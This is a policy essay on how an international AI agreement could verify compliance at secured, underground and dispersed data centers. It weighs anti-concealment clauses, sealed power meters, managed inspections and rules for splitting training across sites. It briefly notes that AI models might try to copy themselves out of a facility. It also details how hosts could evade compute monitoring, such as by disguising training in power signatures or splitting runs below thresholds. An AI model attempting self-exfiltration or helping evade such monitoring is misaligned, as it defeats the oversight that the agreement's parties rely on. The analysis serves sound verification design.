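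An anti-concealment clause is harder to apply to security measures than to roofs and nets. An owner who covers a chiller to protect it from snow can say they didn't intend to hide it. But radio shielding is meant to block foreign intelligence services, including those that would monitor the agreement. The host could say it intended to hinder theft of model weights, not verification, but the same service may be attempting both with the same antenna. An honest operator could therefore fail a test of intent, so the clause needs an express rule for security measures.

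### What serious protection involves

The most detailed public plan is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and security specialists. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It also covers AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the facility, which supporters of an AI agreement would want to prevent too.

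The draft puts all sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the machines that handle weights sit in separate enclaves, and hardware caps how fast data can leave each one. At one megabit per second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about six months. Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives.

The building has continuous walls, soundproofing and no windows except where safety codes require them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and power conditioning prevents outsiders from analyzing the load on the supply line. Only people with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.

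RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter design for sites that only run finished models. It divides the system into tightly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most critical components behave as specified. RAND considers the design buildable today, but recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because it allows little connectivity and few visitors and requires fixed software.

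Fixed software could make such a site easier to verify, because inspectors could approve the software once and then only confirm that nobody had changed it. This would be difficult at a training site, where researchers keep revising their code.

Much of this protection has to be built in from the start. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and warn that companies cannot add facilities and hardware of this kind at short notice. Monitoring equipment, such as meters, is also easier to install before the walls and shielding are finished.

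### What each measure hides

Drafters can sort security measures by what information other parties lose. Some measures are invisible from outside, some remove a signal that other parties could observe, and some remove information about the site itself.

| Measure | Protects against | What other parties lose | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry controls, vetting, escorts | Insiders, intruders | Nothing from outside | Permit, with arrangements for inspectors |
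| Network isolation, limits on outgoing data | Remote theft | Nothing from outside | Permit, with a narrow channel for records |
| Windowless, soundproof hall | Eavesdropping | Very little | Permit at declared sites |
| Radio shielding | Interception of leaked signals | Signals that nearby antennas might collect | Permit if the host supplies agreed readings |
| Power conditioning | Analysis of the supply line | The rhythm of the load | Permit if a meter sits on the chips' side |
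| Secret location | Sabotage, theft | The site's existence | Allow secrecy from the public only |
| Hidden ownership | Targeting of a company | Who controls the site | Allow secrecy from the public only |

Network isolation can help a verifier. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists network isolation and physical monitoring among the defenses against both evasion and leaks. However, an operator who blocks all outgoing data also blocks the workload records that the agreement may require.

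A narrow channel can carry the records without exposing the weights. If each of 20,000 chips produces a one-kilobyte record every hour, the total is 20 megabytes an hour, or about 44 kilobits per second. Copying two terabytes of weights at that rate would take more than 11 years. A thief could steal a smaller model or a few valuable files sooner, so the operator would still need to check what passes through.

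Radio shielding barely reduces what satellites can observe, since it does not hide the construction, substation, cooling plant or heat. It mainly stops antennas near the building from picking up emissions. Operators have a real reason to use it, because Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes leaked emissions among the ways to attack a protected AI system.

The security case for hiding a site from other governments is much weaker. None of the main measures that Thiergart and colleagues list depends on a secret address, and a large site is hard to hide from satellites. Secrecy may help more against saboteurs with few resources. According to Perrigo, the Gladstone report describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could close a $2 billion data center for six months or more. Keeping the address out of public records may deter these saboteurs, and the host can do that while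 declaring the site to other parties.

Hidden ownership can make theft easier. Shah and Feldman note that landlords of shared data centers rarely disclose their tenants, so an American developer may not know that a Chinese company rents the next rack. A confidential register of tenants would help the developer's government as well as the other parties.

### A permitted list or a necessity test

A list of permitted measures would let operators know what is allowed before they build. American drafters could start with the SL5 draft or with *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that analyzes threats and offers basic recommendations.

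China would have reason to distrust a list from those sources. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the US government discourage data centers from buying Chinese components. American and Chinese security standards may each be designed mainly to stop attacks by the other country, so the parties would have to negotiate a common list.

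A short label can also permit too much. "Power conditioning" could cover both a filter that stops outsiders from reading fast changes in the load and a bank of batteries that makes training look like steady work. The list should therefore specify what each measure may block and where, and it should apply only at declared sites. It would need regular updates, since even the SL5 draft is a first version.

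A necessity test would cope better with new technology. It would allow any security measure the host needs, provided that no less obstructive measure would work as well. But it would be hard to decide what the host needs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that, outside classified sites, current standards rarely recommend adequate control of leaked emissions. Both sides could cite this finding, the accuser as proof that ordinary data centers manage without shielding and the host as proof of a dangerous gap.

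To prove its case, the host might also have to explain how an attacker could get in. In the telemetry disputes of the 1980s, the accuser had this problem, because it could not prove its case without revealing secrets. A necessity test would probably lead to long disputes over shielding and power conditioning. It works better for secret locations and hidden ownership, which a host can rarely justify keeping from treaty partners.

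### Substitute information

A duty to supply substitute information avoids most arguments about motive. The host may block a signal if it gives the other parties another way to learn what the signal would have shown about compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* similarly requires a host that gives inspectors less than full access to make every reasonable effort to resolve their concern by other means.

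"Reasonable effort" is too vague a standard for a permanent installation. An annex to an AI agreement could instead pair each security measure with a specific substitute for the information it hides. For example, a site that conditions its power could provide a meter, and one that covers its cooling plant could provide coolant flow and temperature readings. The parties should agree on these pairs in advance, as with workload records.

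A substitute is rarely as independent of the host as the signal it replaces. The monitoring state owns its satellites, but a meter sits in the host's building and depends on the host for power and access. Both sides would need to examine the meter, seal it and test it periodically. They should also keep a spare from the same batch that either side could take apart to look for hidden functions.

A sensor close enough to identify a workload may also collect some of the information the shielding was supposed to protect. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites research that recovered the design of AI models from a chip's magnetic signals. The sealed device could analyze its readings on site and send out only totals and alarms, but the inspecting state would then have to trust the analysis as well as the sensor.

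### Managed access for inspectors

Managed access lets inspectors check a sensitive site without seeing everything in it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, a host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms that they pick at random. The method has been tested little in real disputes because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

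The nuclear inspection system's Model Additional Protocol of 1997 also lets a host arrange managed access to protect commercial secrets or a site's physical security, as long as inspectors can still look for undeclared nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that the protocol was necessary because, after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret nuclear program in Iraq that annual visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed. Managed access to a declared data center would reveal just as little about a hidden one.

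At an AI site, the operator could turn off screens and cover labels, while inspectors could leave their own electronics outside and use jointly approved tools that never leave the building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. As with re-running training, 60 random checks would very probably expose a host that had altered 5 percent of its servers.

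Delays limit what inspectors can learn from these visits. Under the chemical weapons text reproduced by FAS, the host has up to 24 hours to bring inspectors from their point of entry to the site's perimeter, where the parties agree on that perimeter. Chemical traces may survive that long, but an operator can stop a training run and wipe the chips' memory in minutes. Inspectors should concentrate on things that are harder to change in a day, such as the number of chips, their connections and the seals on the meters.

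Between visits, the parties could jointly monitor data center gates. Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty, which let inspectors at former missile factories weigh and scan departing vehicles without entering the vehicles or the factories. They suggest that sensitive data centers could have more automated checks and fewer visits. Scher and Thiergart also suggest aiming cameras at the chips to show whether anyone removes or modifies them, and estimate that joint gate monitoring would take less than two years to set up. Gate monitoring could stop people from taking out a truckload of chips, but could not easily stop them from carrying out model weights on a pocket-sized drive.

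### A shielded hall with sealed meters

Suppose a host declares that a shielded hall contains 20,000 H100s, which answer customers' questions and do no training. The host lets inspectors count the chips and installs sealed power meters that take ten readings a second. The meters sit between the power-conditioning equipment and the chips, because a meter on the grid side of that equipment would record a smoothed signal.

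The chip count limits how much computation the hall can perform. By the standard formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the maximum is 5.2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. A power draw well above the expected 26 megawatts would suggest undeclared equipment.

The meters are much less informative about how many operations the chips performed, because energy per operation varies with the number format and the data. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to up to 41 percent of the chip's capacity while keeping its total energy use normal-looking. They also calculated how much hidden work a verifier could not rule out. The table applies their percentages to the hall only as an illustration, because they have not extended the calculation to many chips.

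| What the inspecting state knows | Hidden work it could not exclude | In this hall over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use, the declared work and its number format | 116% of capacity | 6.0 × 10^25 operations |
| The same, plus the results of re-running the work at a known chip speed | 34% | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| The same, if hidden work resembles two tested AI workloads and idle power is better known | 5.9% | 3.1 × 10^24 |

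The first figure exceeds 100 percent because hidden work can use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. It falls to 66 percent if the hidden work uses the 16-bit format common in training. Even the first row assumes that the state can confirm the declared work, which the host's offer does not allow. The last row depends on a reading of the chips' clock speed that no verifier can yet obtain. Even with that reading, hidden work could use three times as much compute as the largest training run that MIRI's draft would permit.

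Fluctuations in power use may reveal more than the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a large training run, whose power use rises and falls about once a second. In five-minute recordings, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise found was to vary the work done at each step by extreme amounts, which evaded detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, however, the meter detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

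These results apply to a run that dominates the site, but a month-long run at MIRI's ceiling needs only 5 percent of this hall. The simulation's background included smaller training runs that together used 5 percent of the workload's peak power, so the inspecting state could miss a prohibited run of that size. It might also get a false alarm from a customer's scientific work because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from heavy computing such as climate simulation.

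Sensors on individual chips would narrow the gap. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip doing permitted work. The system then detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. But if an operator trains a model during the initial recording, the system can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of failure, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording.

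With only the meters and the chip count, the inspecting state would know roughly how large the hall is and when it is busy. It would not know which models the chips were running, whether a small part of the hall was training one, or what was on the encrypted drives that staff carried out. Without cameras or gate monitoring, it also could not tell whether the host had replaced chips since the count.

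### Whether the exception becomes cover

Critics can fairly object that a government planning to cheat would use any security exception. It could shield a hall, restrict visits and describe every refusal as protection against theft. The temptation may grow as governments take over protecting AI companies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility. A government that agreed could classify far more of what happens at those developers' sites.

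Drafters can reduce this danger by making the exception conditional on substitute information. A host that shields a hall and refuses the meters would then have no exemption, whatever its motive. An illustrative clause might read:

> (1) A measure that protects a declared data center against theft or sabotage is not a concealment measure if the Annex lists it and the host Party supplies the information that the Annex requires for it. (2) The host Party shall begin supplying the information before the measure comes into use. If the supply stops for more than seven days, the exemption lapses until the supply resumes. (3) A Party may withhold a site's location and ownership from the public, but not from the other Parties. (4) During an inspection, a Party may restrict access to protect model weights, code or customers' data, but shall then offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

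Paragraph 1 does not exempt undeclared sites. The seven-day grace period in paragraph 2 is a guess at how long it takes to replace a broken meter. A host could abuse it by breaking the meter repeatedly, so the parties may also want a yearly limit on interruptions.

The condition does not help when the substitute is too weak. The meters in the shielded hall would be too weak to verify a limit on training, because a host could supply every reading on time and still run a prohibited project within the margin of error. If an agreement caps a country's total computing, the parties could solve this by counting a shielded hall at its full capacity unless the host proves that it used less. That rule would not work for a ceiling on individual training runs, because almost every large hall could exceed the ceiling. For such a ceiling, the parties should either permit shielding only with workload records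 and random re-runs, or accept that they cannot verify compliance at shielded sites.

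## Underground, hardened and dispersed data centers

Shielding a data hall to protect model weights leaves the building visible to satellites, but a host that also wants to protect its chips from bombs and drones may put them underground. From orbit, a tunnel built to survive an attack looks the same as one built to hide a violation. A company can also make monitoring harder without having either purpose, by spreading its chips across many ordinary sites to use spare electricity or be closer to customers.

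Drafters can judge each site by its purpose, ban certain locations, or require notice. The best-documented precedent for underground sites is a nuclear plant.

### Why purpose is a poor test

Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the plant in September 2009, after Western intelligence services had already found it. Iran said it had built a protected site because of threats of military attack. The threats were real, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Fordow, which Scher and colleagues list among their precedents for using force against a dangerous technology. Fordow was both protected and, until 2009, secret. If a clause prohibited building data centers underground only when the host intended to hide something, any host could give the same explanation as Iran, perhaps truthfully.

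If an agreement bans data centers from certain locations, nobody has to prove why one was built there. START I similarly prohibited intercontinental missiles at space-launch facilities, which made monitoring easier. But the parties gave up little by accepting that ban, whereas a ban on underground data centers would leave data centers exposed to attack. It would also affect existing businesses. Iron Mountain, a storage company, runs an underground data center in western Pennsylvania, one of several such sites that the trade press describes in articles such as TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers*.

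Requiring notice burdens an honest host less, provided the agreement requires it early enough. Under an older IAEA rule, a state had to submit a plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A revised rule, which Iran accepted in 2003, requires the design as soon as the state decides to build. In 2007 Iran announced it was returning to the older rule, and the IAEA objected that Iran could not do that alone. The older rule would have let Iran dig and equip Fordow without telling anyone.

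MIRI's draft treaty has a similar gap. Article V requires 14 days' notice before chips move but no notice before construction starts, so the other parties might first hear of an underground site when it is ready for chips.

There is little public evidence about AI work in such places. *Hardened compute* (Miller, 2026), a trade article, reports that governments and companies are investing in fortified underground data centers, but it does not establish that anyone is training large models in them. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, though they expect this may change. Claims that a particular tunnel or bunker houses a secret training cluster are speculation unless there is evidence of its chips, power use or heat.

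### What burial hides

The roof of an ordinary data center already hides the chips, so burying the facility conceals less than it might seem to. The other parties to an agreement mainly lose the ability to watch construction by satellite. They also lose the heat from the roof and the size of the building as clues to what is inside.

A host that puts a data center underground still has to release its heat at the surface. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site that draws 100 megawatts has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat continuously. The surrounding rock absorbs heat too slowly, since heat spreads only a few meters into rock in six weeks. The host can instead release the heat into a river or the sea, which takes about 2.4 cubic meters of water every second if the water is allowed to warm by 10 degrees Celsius. Cooling towers that worked entirely by evaporation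 would use about 3,500 metric tons of water a day and release it as vapor.

Power lines are easier to hide than heat. Scher and colleagues note that a host can bury a transmission line, but that the work takes a long time and is visible to satellites. A host could also take over a site that already has a large power supply, so they suggest inspecting aluminum smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centers. Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors as a covert source of power, since the United States alone has at least 100, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A reactor would eliminate the power line but add to the heat. If it converted a third of its heat into electricity, supplying 100 megawatts would release another 200 megawatts of heat.

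Digging also leaves traces. The Ajman data center that the Federation of American Scientists followed by satellite has a planned capacity of 100 megawatts and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. To build tunnels with the same floor area and a height of five meters, the host would have to remove 500,000 cubic meters of rock. Rock takes up about 50 percent more space once broken, so moving it would take 50,000 truckloads of 15 cubic meters each. A layout one-fifth the size would still require 10,000 truckloads.

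A data center inside an existing mine would add few new features for an analyst to notice, because the mine already has a power supply, ventilation shafts and heaps of waste rock.

### Comparing 100 megawatts with 5

The traces matter only if a cluster large enough to break the agreement leaves traces large enough to notice. An H100 chip uses 700 watts. The calculation below doubles this to 1.4 kilowatts per installed chip to cover the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. That figure is slightly higher than the one Scher and Thiergart assume. The calculation also assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

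| | 100 megawatts | 5 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Installed H100s | About 71,000 | About 3,600 |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 10 hours | 8 days |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | 41 days | 2.2 years |
| Water needed, if it warms by 10 degrees | 2.4 cubic meters a second | 0.12 cubic meters a second |
| Truckloads of rock, at Ajman's ratio of floor area to power | 50,000 | 2,500 |

Other parties would probably notice the larger site. It needs about as much power as Dayton, Ohio, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025). Industry projects usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, and tunneling would probably add to that. Intelligence services would therefore have many chances to photograph the trucks, the substation and the cooling plant, though they might still mistake the site for something else, such as a military headquarters.

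The smaller site would probably escape notice unless someone informed on it or traced its chips. It needs no more power than one of the 20 halls planned at Ajman, and its excavation would look like that for a modest road tunnel. Its 3,600 chips put it between two cluster sizes that Scher and colleagues consider. They expect clusters of 10,000 H100s to be relatively easy to find, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000. They rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at 10,000 chips and do not list it as useful at 1,000.

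How much this matters depends on the agreement's compute limit. A 5-megawatt site would have to run undiscovered for more than two years to exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The same site could exceed the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft in just over a week, or in two days with chips that do four times as much computing per watt. Article VIII of the draft restricts research on more efficient AI chips, and Scher and colleagues say one reason is that such chips would make concealment easier.

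### Threats of sabotage as a reason to dig

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's co-founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state considering a bid for world domination through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert means or cyberattack and, if those failed, perhaps with missiles. That expectation alone might deter it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, keeping this arrangement stable requires clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centers built away from cities.

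This kind of deterrence works only if the data centers remain vulnerable, which gives each government a reason to protect its own. Deep tunnels are one of the strongest forms of protection.

Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement explicitly permits "Protective Actions" against a prohibited superintelligence project, including chip seizures, sabotage and military strikes. Except in emergencies, a party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement explaining its targets and the conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

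The same draft makes data centers easier targets. Article V gathers chips into declared facilities, where, according to its commentary, they are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Scher and colleagues chose not to require sites away from cities, partly because they expect that attackers could usually shut down a data center without much harm to its surroundings, but this is unlikely to reassure a host.

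Governments also have reason to harden data centers against military attack, regardless of any AI agreement. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from the fire suppression systems. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute, drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain. A second strike hit Amazon's Bahrain operation in April. The World Economic Forum (2026) called this the first time in modern conflict that large commercial data centers had become explicit targets.

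Since then, security executives have told Forbes that demand for hardened sites is growing, especially for defenses against drones. These defenses do not have to be underground, and thick walls and interceptors do not block the view from above. However, nets hung over cooling equipment to stop drones could revive the Soviet-American argument about nets over silos. A host can therefore cite the Gulf strikes as a good reason to build thick walls, but they are a weaker reason to dig a deep tunnel.

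### Can an agreement remove the motive?

A cautious host state might build its data centers underground even if it intended to comply with the agreement. Supporters of Article XII can reply that a compliant state has nothing to fear, because the draft requires credible evidence and treats force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues also argue that stating the conditions for force openly makes abuse less likely than leaving them unstated. But the attacker judges the evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. The United States and China can each block the Council's decisions, so if either bombed a data center by mistake, it could apparently block a finding against itself.

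Another reply is that the threat of attack exists with or without Article XII. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the original argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a decisive advantage. If that is right, leaving out Article XII would not remove the motive to harden data centers, but it would avoid putting a right to attack in the same document that requires hosts to report where their chips are.

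Hardening could also make a crisis more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Protecting nuclear missiles is usually thought to reduce the temptation to strike first, because the other side can still retaliate. Hardening a data center may instead tempt a rival to strike before the work is finished. People who rely on sabotage as a deterrent could take this as a reason to limit burial, while people who doubt that such threats are wise could take it as a reason not to rely on them.

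Burying a data center does not make it invulnerable. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* summarizes a deterrence proposal whose possible targets include the energy infrastructure that training depends on. An attacker who cannot reach the chips can hit the substation or the cooling plant, which would force the host to switch the chips off within minutes. The chips would survive, so the attack would delay the project without destroying it.

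Scher and colleagues mention two less violent alternatives to bombing that would make a tunnel's depth much less important. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that let either side shut them down permanently. They could also require chips to have regular approval from several parties to keep working. But a host would worry that a rival might disable its hospitals' or banks' computing in an unrelated quarrel. The draft leaves out both ideas and relies on what its commentary calls minimal deterrence methods.

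### Four rules for underground sites

Missile silos show that a site can be both protected and visible. They are underground and hardened, but satellites can count them because their lids, fences and access roads are on the surface. The parties to START I also gave each other the coordinates of their declared strategic arms. A similar approach for data centers would let the host bury the chips while keeping enough of the supporting equipment in view.

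| Rule | What other parties gain | How a host could get around it | Cost to an honest host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before excavation | Time to watch the digging and estimate the site's size | Call the tunnel a mine or a subway | Low |
| Exposed cooling equipment | A continuing estimate of power use | Release some of the heat into a river or the sea | The equipment is open to attack |
| Ban on burial above a power limit | A violation that is simple to prove | Build several sites below the limit | Large sites are open to attack |
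| Inspection in exchange for burial | A chip count and access to meters | Delay or restrict the inspectors | Foreigners enter a protected site |

A notice requirement is the least burdensome of these options and, like a duty to declare, does not require the accuser to prove a motive. But states dig for many reasons, so an unexplained tunnel is not a violation until someone links it to computing. The rule should also cover existing mines and bunkers, where the host may not need to excavate. For those, the notice period could start when work begins on installing power or cooling for chips.

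A rule on exposed equipment should cover the equipment that releases heat, such as cooling towers or banks of large fans, because it usually has to be outdoors. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors even at ordinary data centers, and substations in hot, dry countries may be too. A site that releases its heat into a river instead should report the water's flow and temperature at its intake and outlet. For example, a flow of 2.4 cubic meters per second warmed by 10 degrees Celsius would confirm a declared load of 100 megawatts. Requiring exposed equipment also leaves part of the site vulnerable to attack, which some governments will see as the rule's purpose. The host could reduce the risk with walls and air defenses, as long as the equipment remains visible from above.

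A ban above a power limit is weaker than it looks. A limit of 10 megawatts, roughly the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect, would cover the sites that other parties are most likely to find anyway and would permit the 5-megawatt tunnel. A limit of 1 megawatt would cover that tunnel but would not help anyone find it. A ban makes most sense in an agreement without inspectors, because the parties would have no other way to resolve doubts about a large underground site.

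Where inspectors are available, giving them access is a better condition for allowing a data center to be built underground. They could count the chips before the site starts operating and install meters inside. Until the methods for checking what chips compute are ready, inspectors at an underground site, as at any other, could establish its size but not whether it complies with a training limit.

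These rules work best in combination. An illustrative clause might read:

> (1) A Party shall notify the other Parties at least 90 days before work begins to excavate an underground data center for a covered chip cluster, or to equip an existing underground space for one. (2) The equipment that releases the site's heat shall remain visible from above. If the heat goes into water or another building, the Party shall supply continuous readings of the amount. (3) Before the site begins operating, inspectors may count its chips and install the meters listed in the Annex. (4) A Party that meets these conditions may bury or harden a data center for any reason.

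The 90-day period is a guess, long enough to schedule satellite images and ask questions before digging starts. Paragraph 1 sets no minimum power because small sites are the hardest to find, although a dishonest host could still leave one unreported. Paragraph 4 makes the host's motive irrelevant, so a government can protect its data centers without proving that it fears an attack. If a host refuses the readings or the inspectors, the ordinary concealment clause applies to the burial of the data center.

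### Dispersed sites

Dispersed data centers need a different rule because no single site is hidden or unusual. Suppose a company put Ajman's 20 halls in 20 towns, with 5 megawatts in each. The total capacity would still be 100 megawatts, but each site would be too small for satellites to recognize reliably. The company might have done this because no single town could supply 100 megawatts. Hosts may also disperse capacity to limit what an enemy can destroy in one attack, just as others use tunnels for protection.

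A ban on dispersed data centers would be unreasonable, since even companies with no interest in secrecy need more than one site. Article V of MIRI's draft forbids parties to house AI chips in so many places that monitoring them all becomes infeasible, and lets the agreement's technical body order further consolidation. This is sensible in principle, but the article sets no limit on the number of sites. Whether monitoring is infeasible depends on how many inspectors the body can afford, and either the United States or China could veto a consolidation order.

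A numerical limit on declared sites would be clearer. The parties could base it on how many inspections they are willing to fund. If they can pay for 200 routine visits a year in one country and want to inspect every site twice, that country could have at most 100 sites with covered chip clusters. Once the country reached its limit, a company that wanted to open another site would have to close one, put its chips in an existing site, or pay for the extra visits. Smaller companies and universities would find this hardest, so the agreement should let them keep using their chips remotely after moving them to a shared facility, as MIRI's draft does.

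The limit would make data centers less secure, because fewer and larger sites are better targets. Parties that insist on consolidation should therefore be more willing to accept hardening at the sites that remain. A limit on the number of sites does not solve the separate problem of determining whether the chips at several declared sites are working together on one prohibited training run.

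## Preventing training from being split across undeclared sites

A per-site limit on training fails if several sites can train one model together. Suppose an agreement barred any data center from using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model. Twenty data centers could each contribute 5 × 10^23 FLOP to the same model, for a total of 10^25 FLOP, and all would comply. Even a party that knew exactly what every chip had done would have no violation to report. Drafters therefore have to define when work at separate sites counts toward a single limit before anyone can usefully look for violations.

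SALT II avoided this problem by limiting national totals. Article III, in the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each party a combined total of 2,400 strategic launchers, bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, in any mix. Moving a missile to another base left the total unchanged. But a national limit on computing power would not enforce a ceiling on individual training runs. A country with a million H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform 10^24 operations in about 42 minutes, so the limit would have to be extremely low to prevent a run of that size.

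A ban on training at more than one site would be too broad, because large companies already do it openly. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. They call this distributed training, in which one organization coordinates distant sites. In decentralized training, separate owners or volunteers contribute chips without a central coordinator.

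Companies mainly want to use several sites because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get the power.

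### SALT II's promise not to circumvent

In Article XII of SALT II, each party promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". In Article XIII, they also promised not to accept international obligations that would conflict with the treaty. Article XII is very broad, but the treaty did not define circumvention. The negotiators attached several interpretive texts to the article on concealment but none to Article XII.

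Article IX of the ABM Treaty had been more specific. It barred the parties from transferring treaty-limited missile defenses to other states or deploying them outside their own territory. During the SALT II talks, America's European allies feared that the agreement might similarly prevent the United States from sharing cruise missile technology with them. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* reports that their worries became public in the United States in December 1977, around a meeting of NATO ministers. American defense officials said that Moscow did want to restrict the spread of cruise missiles.

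An earlier Ford administration proposal, now at the Ford Library, would have deleted the articles on transfer and circumvention from the joint draft and postponed both issues, to reach an agreement before the SALT I Interim Agreement expired in October 1977. The final treaty kept the general promise not to circumvent the treaty but did not explicitly ban transfers. The two governments never settled what that promise covered. Washington maintained that it did not affect cooperation with allies, while Moscow maintained that it restricted transfers.

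A similar dispute could easily arise over AI chips. If an American company sold 50,000 chips to a data center in an allied country outside the agreement, China could call the sale circumvention, while the United States could call it ordinary trade. A general clause against circumvention is useful for methods that nobody foresaw, but chip exports and rentals need specific rules because they are foreseeable.

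### When separate chips count as one cluster

The version of MIRI's draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires covered chip clusters to be in declared facilities. A cluster is covered if its chips together exceed 16 H100s in computing speed or memory and meet at least one of three conditions: they are in the same place, the connections between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or they are "networked to perform workloads together".

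| Arrangement | Same place | Fast connection | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unconnected eight-chip servers in one building, with different owners | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Two ten-chip sites on a fast private link, doing separate jobs | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A hundred 16-chip sites training one model over the internet | Not covered | Unclear | Covered |
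| Volunteers' computers simulating proteins | Not covered | Unclear | Covered, if their chips count as AI chips |

The location test is the easiest to apply because an inspector only has to count chips. But it also groups chips with unrelated owners, such as tenants of the same building. The draft does not specify whether two buildings on one campus count as one location.

The bandwidth test extends the definition to separate buildings connected by a fast link. Inspectors can check it from the networking equipment, without learning what the chips compute. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower, which should protect hobbyists. But the definition adds up the bandwidth between machines without specifying which connections count. Thirty offices with ordinary one-gigabit internet access might together exceed the limit, even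 if they never exchanged data. Counting only dedicated links would solve this.

Only the joint-work test covers a training run over slow connections, because it sets no minimum speed and no maximum distance. It is also the hardest to verify, because it depends on what the chips are doing. The word "workloads" makes the test broader than necessary. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. The draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that owners can repurpose for AI, so the project could count as one cluster that thousands of volunteers would have to move into declared facilities. "Networked to train the same model" would be a better test.

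The definition also begins with "any set of AI chips", which, read literally, would include chips owned by strangers on different continents. Scher and colleagues' examples, such as three servers in one building, show that they did not intend this. Drafters should delete the phrase.

Scher and colleagues included memory in the definition to make illicit distributed training harder. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that limiting each site's computing power is not enough and recommends adding a memory limit, chip tracking and whistleblower programs.

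### The arithmetic of small clusters

A cluster of exactly 16 H100s falls just outside the definition. At 40 percent of peak speed, it performs

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second.

Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50 percent utilization and a number format that the chip processes twice as fast. They consider even two years somewhat impractical, which is one reason they set the threshold at 16.

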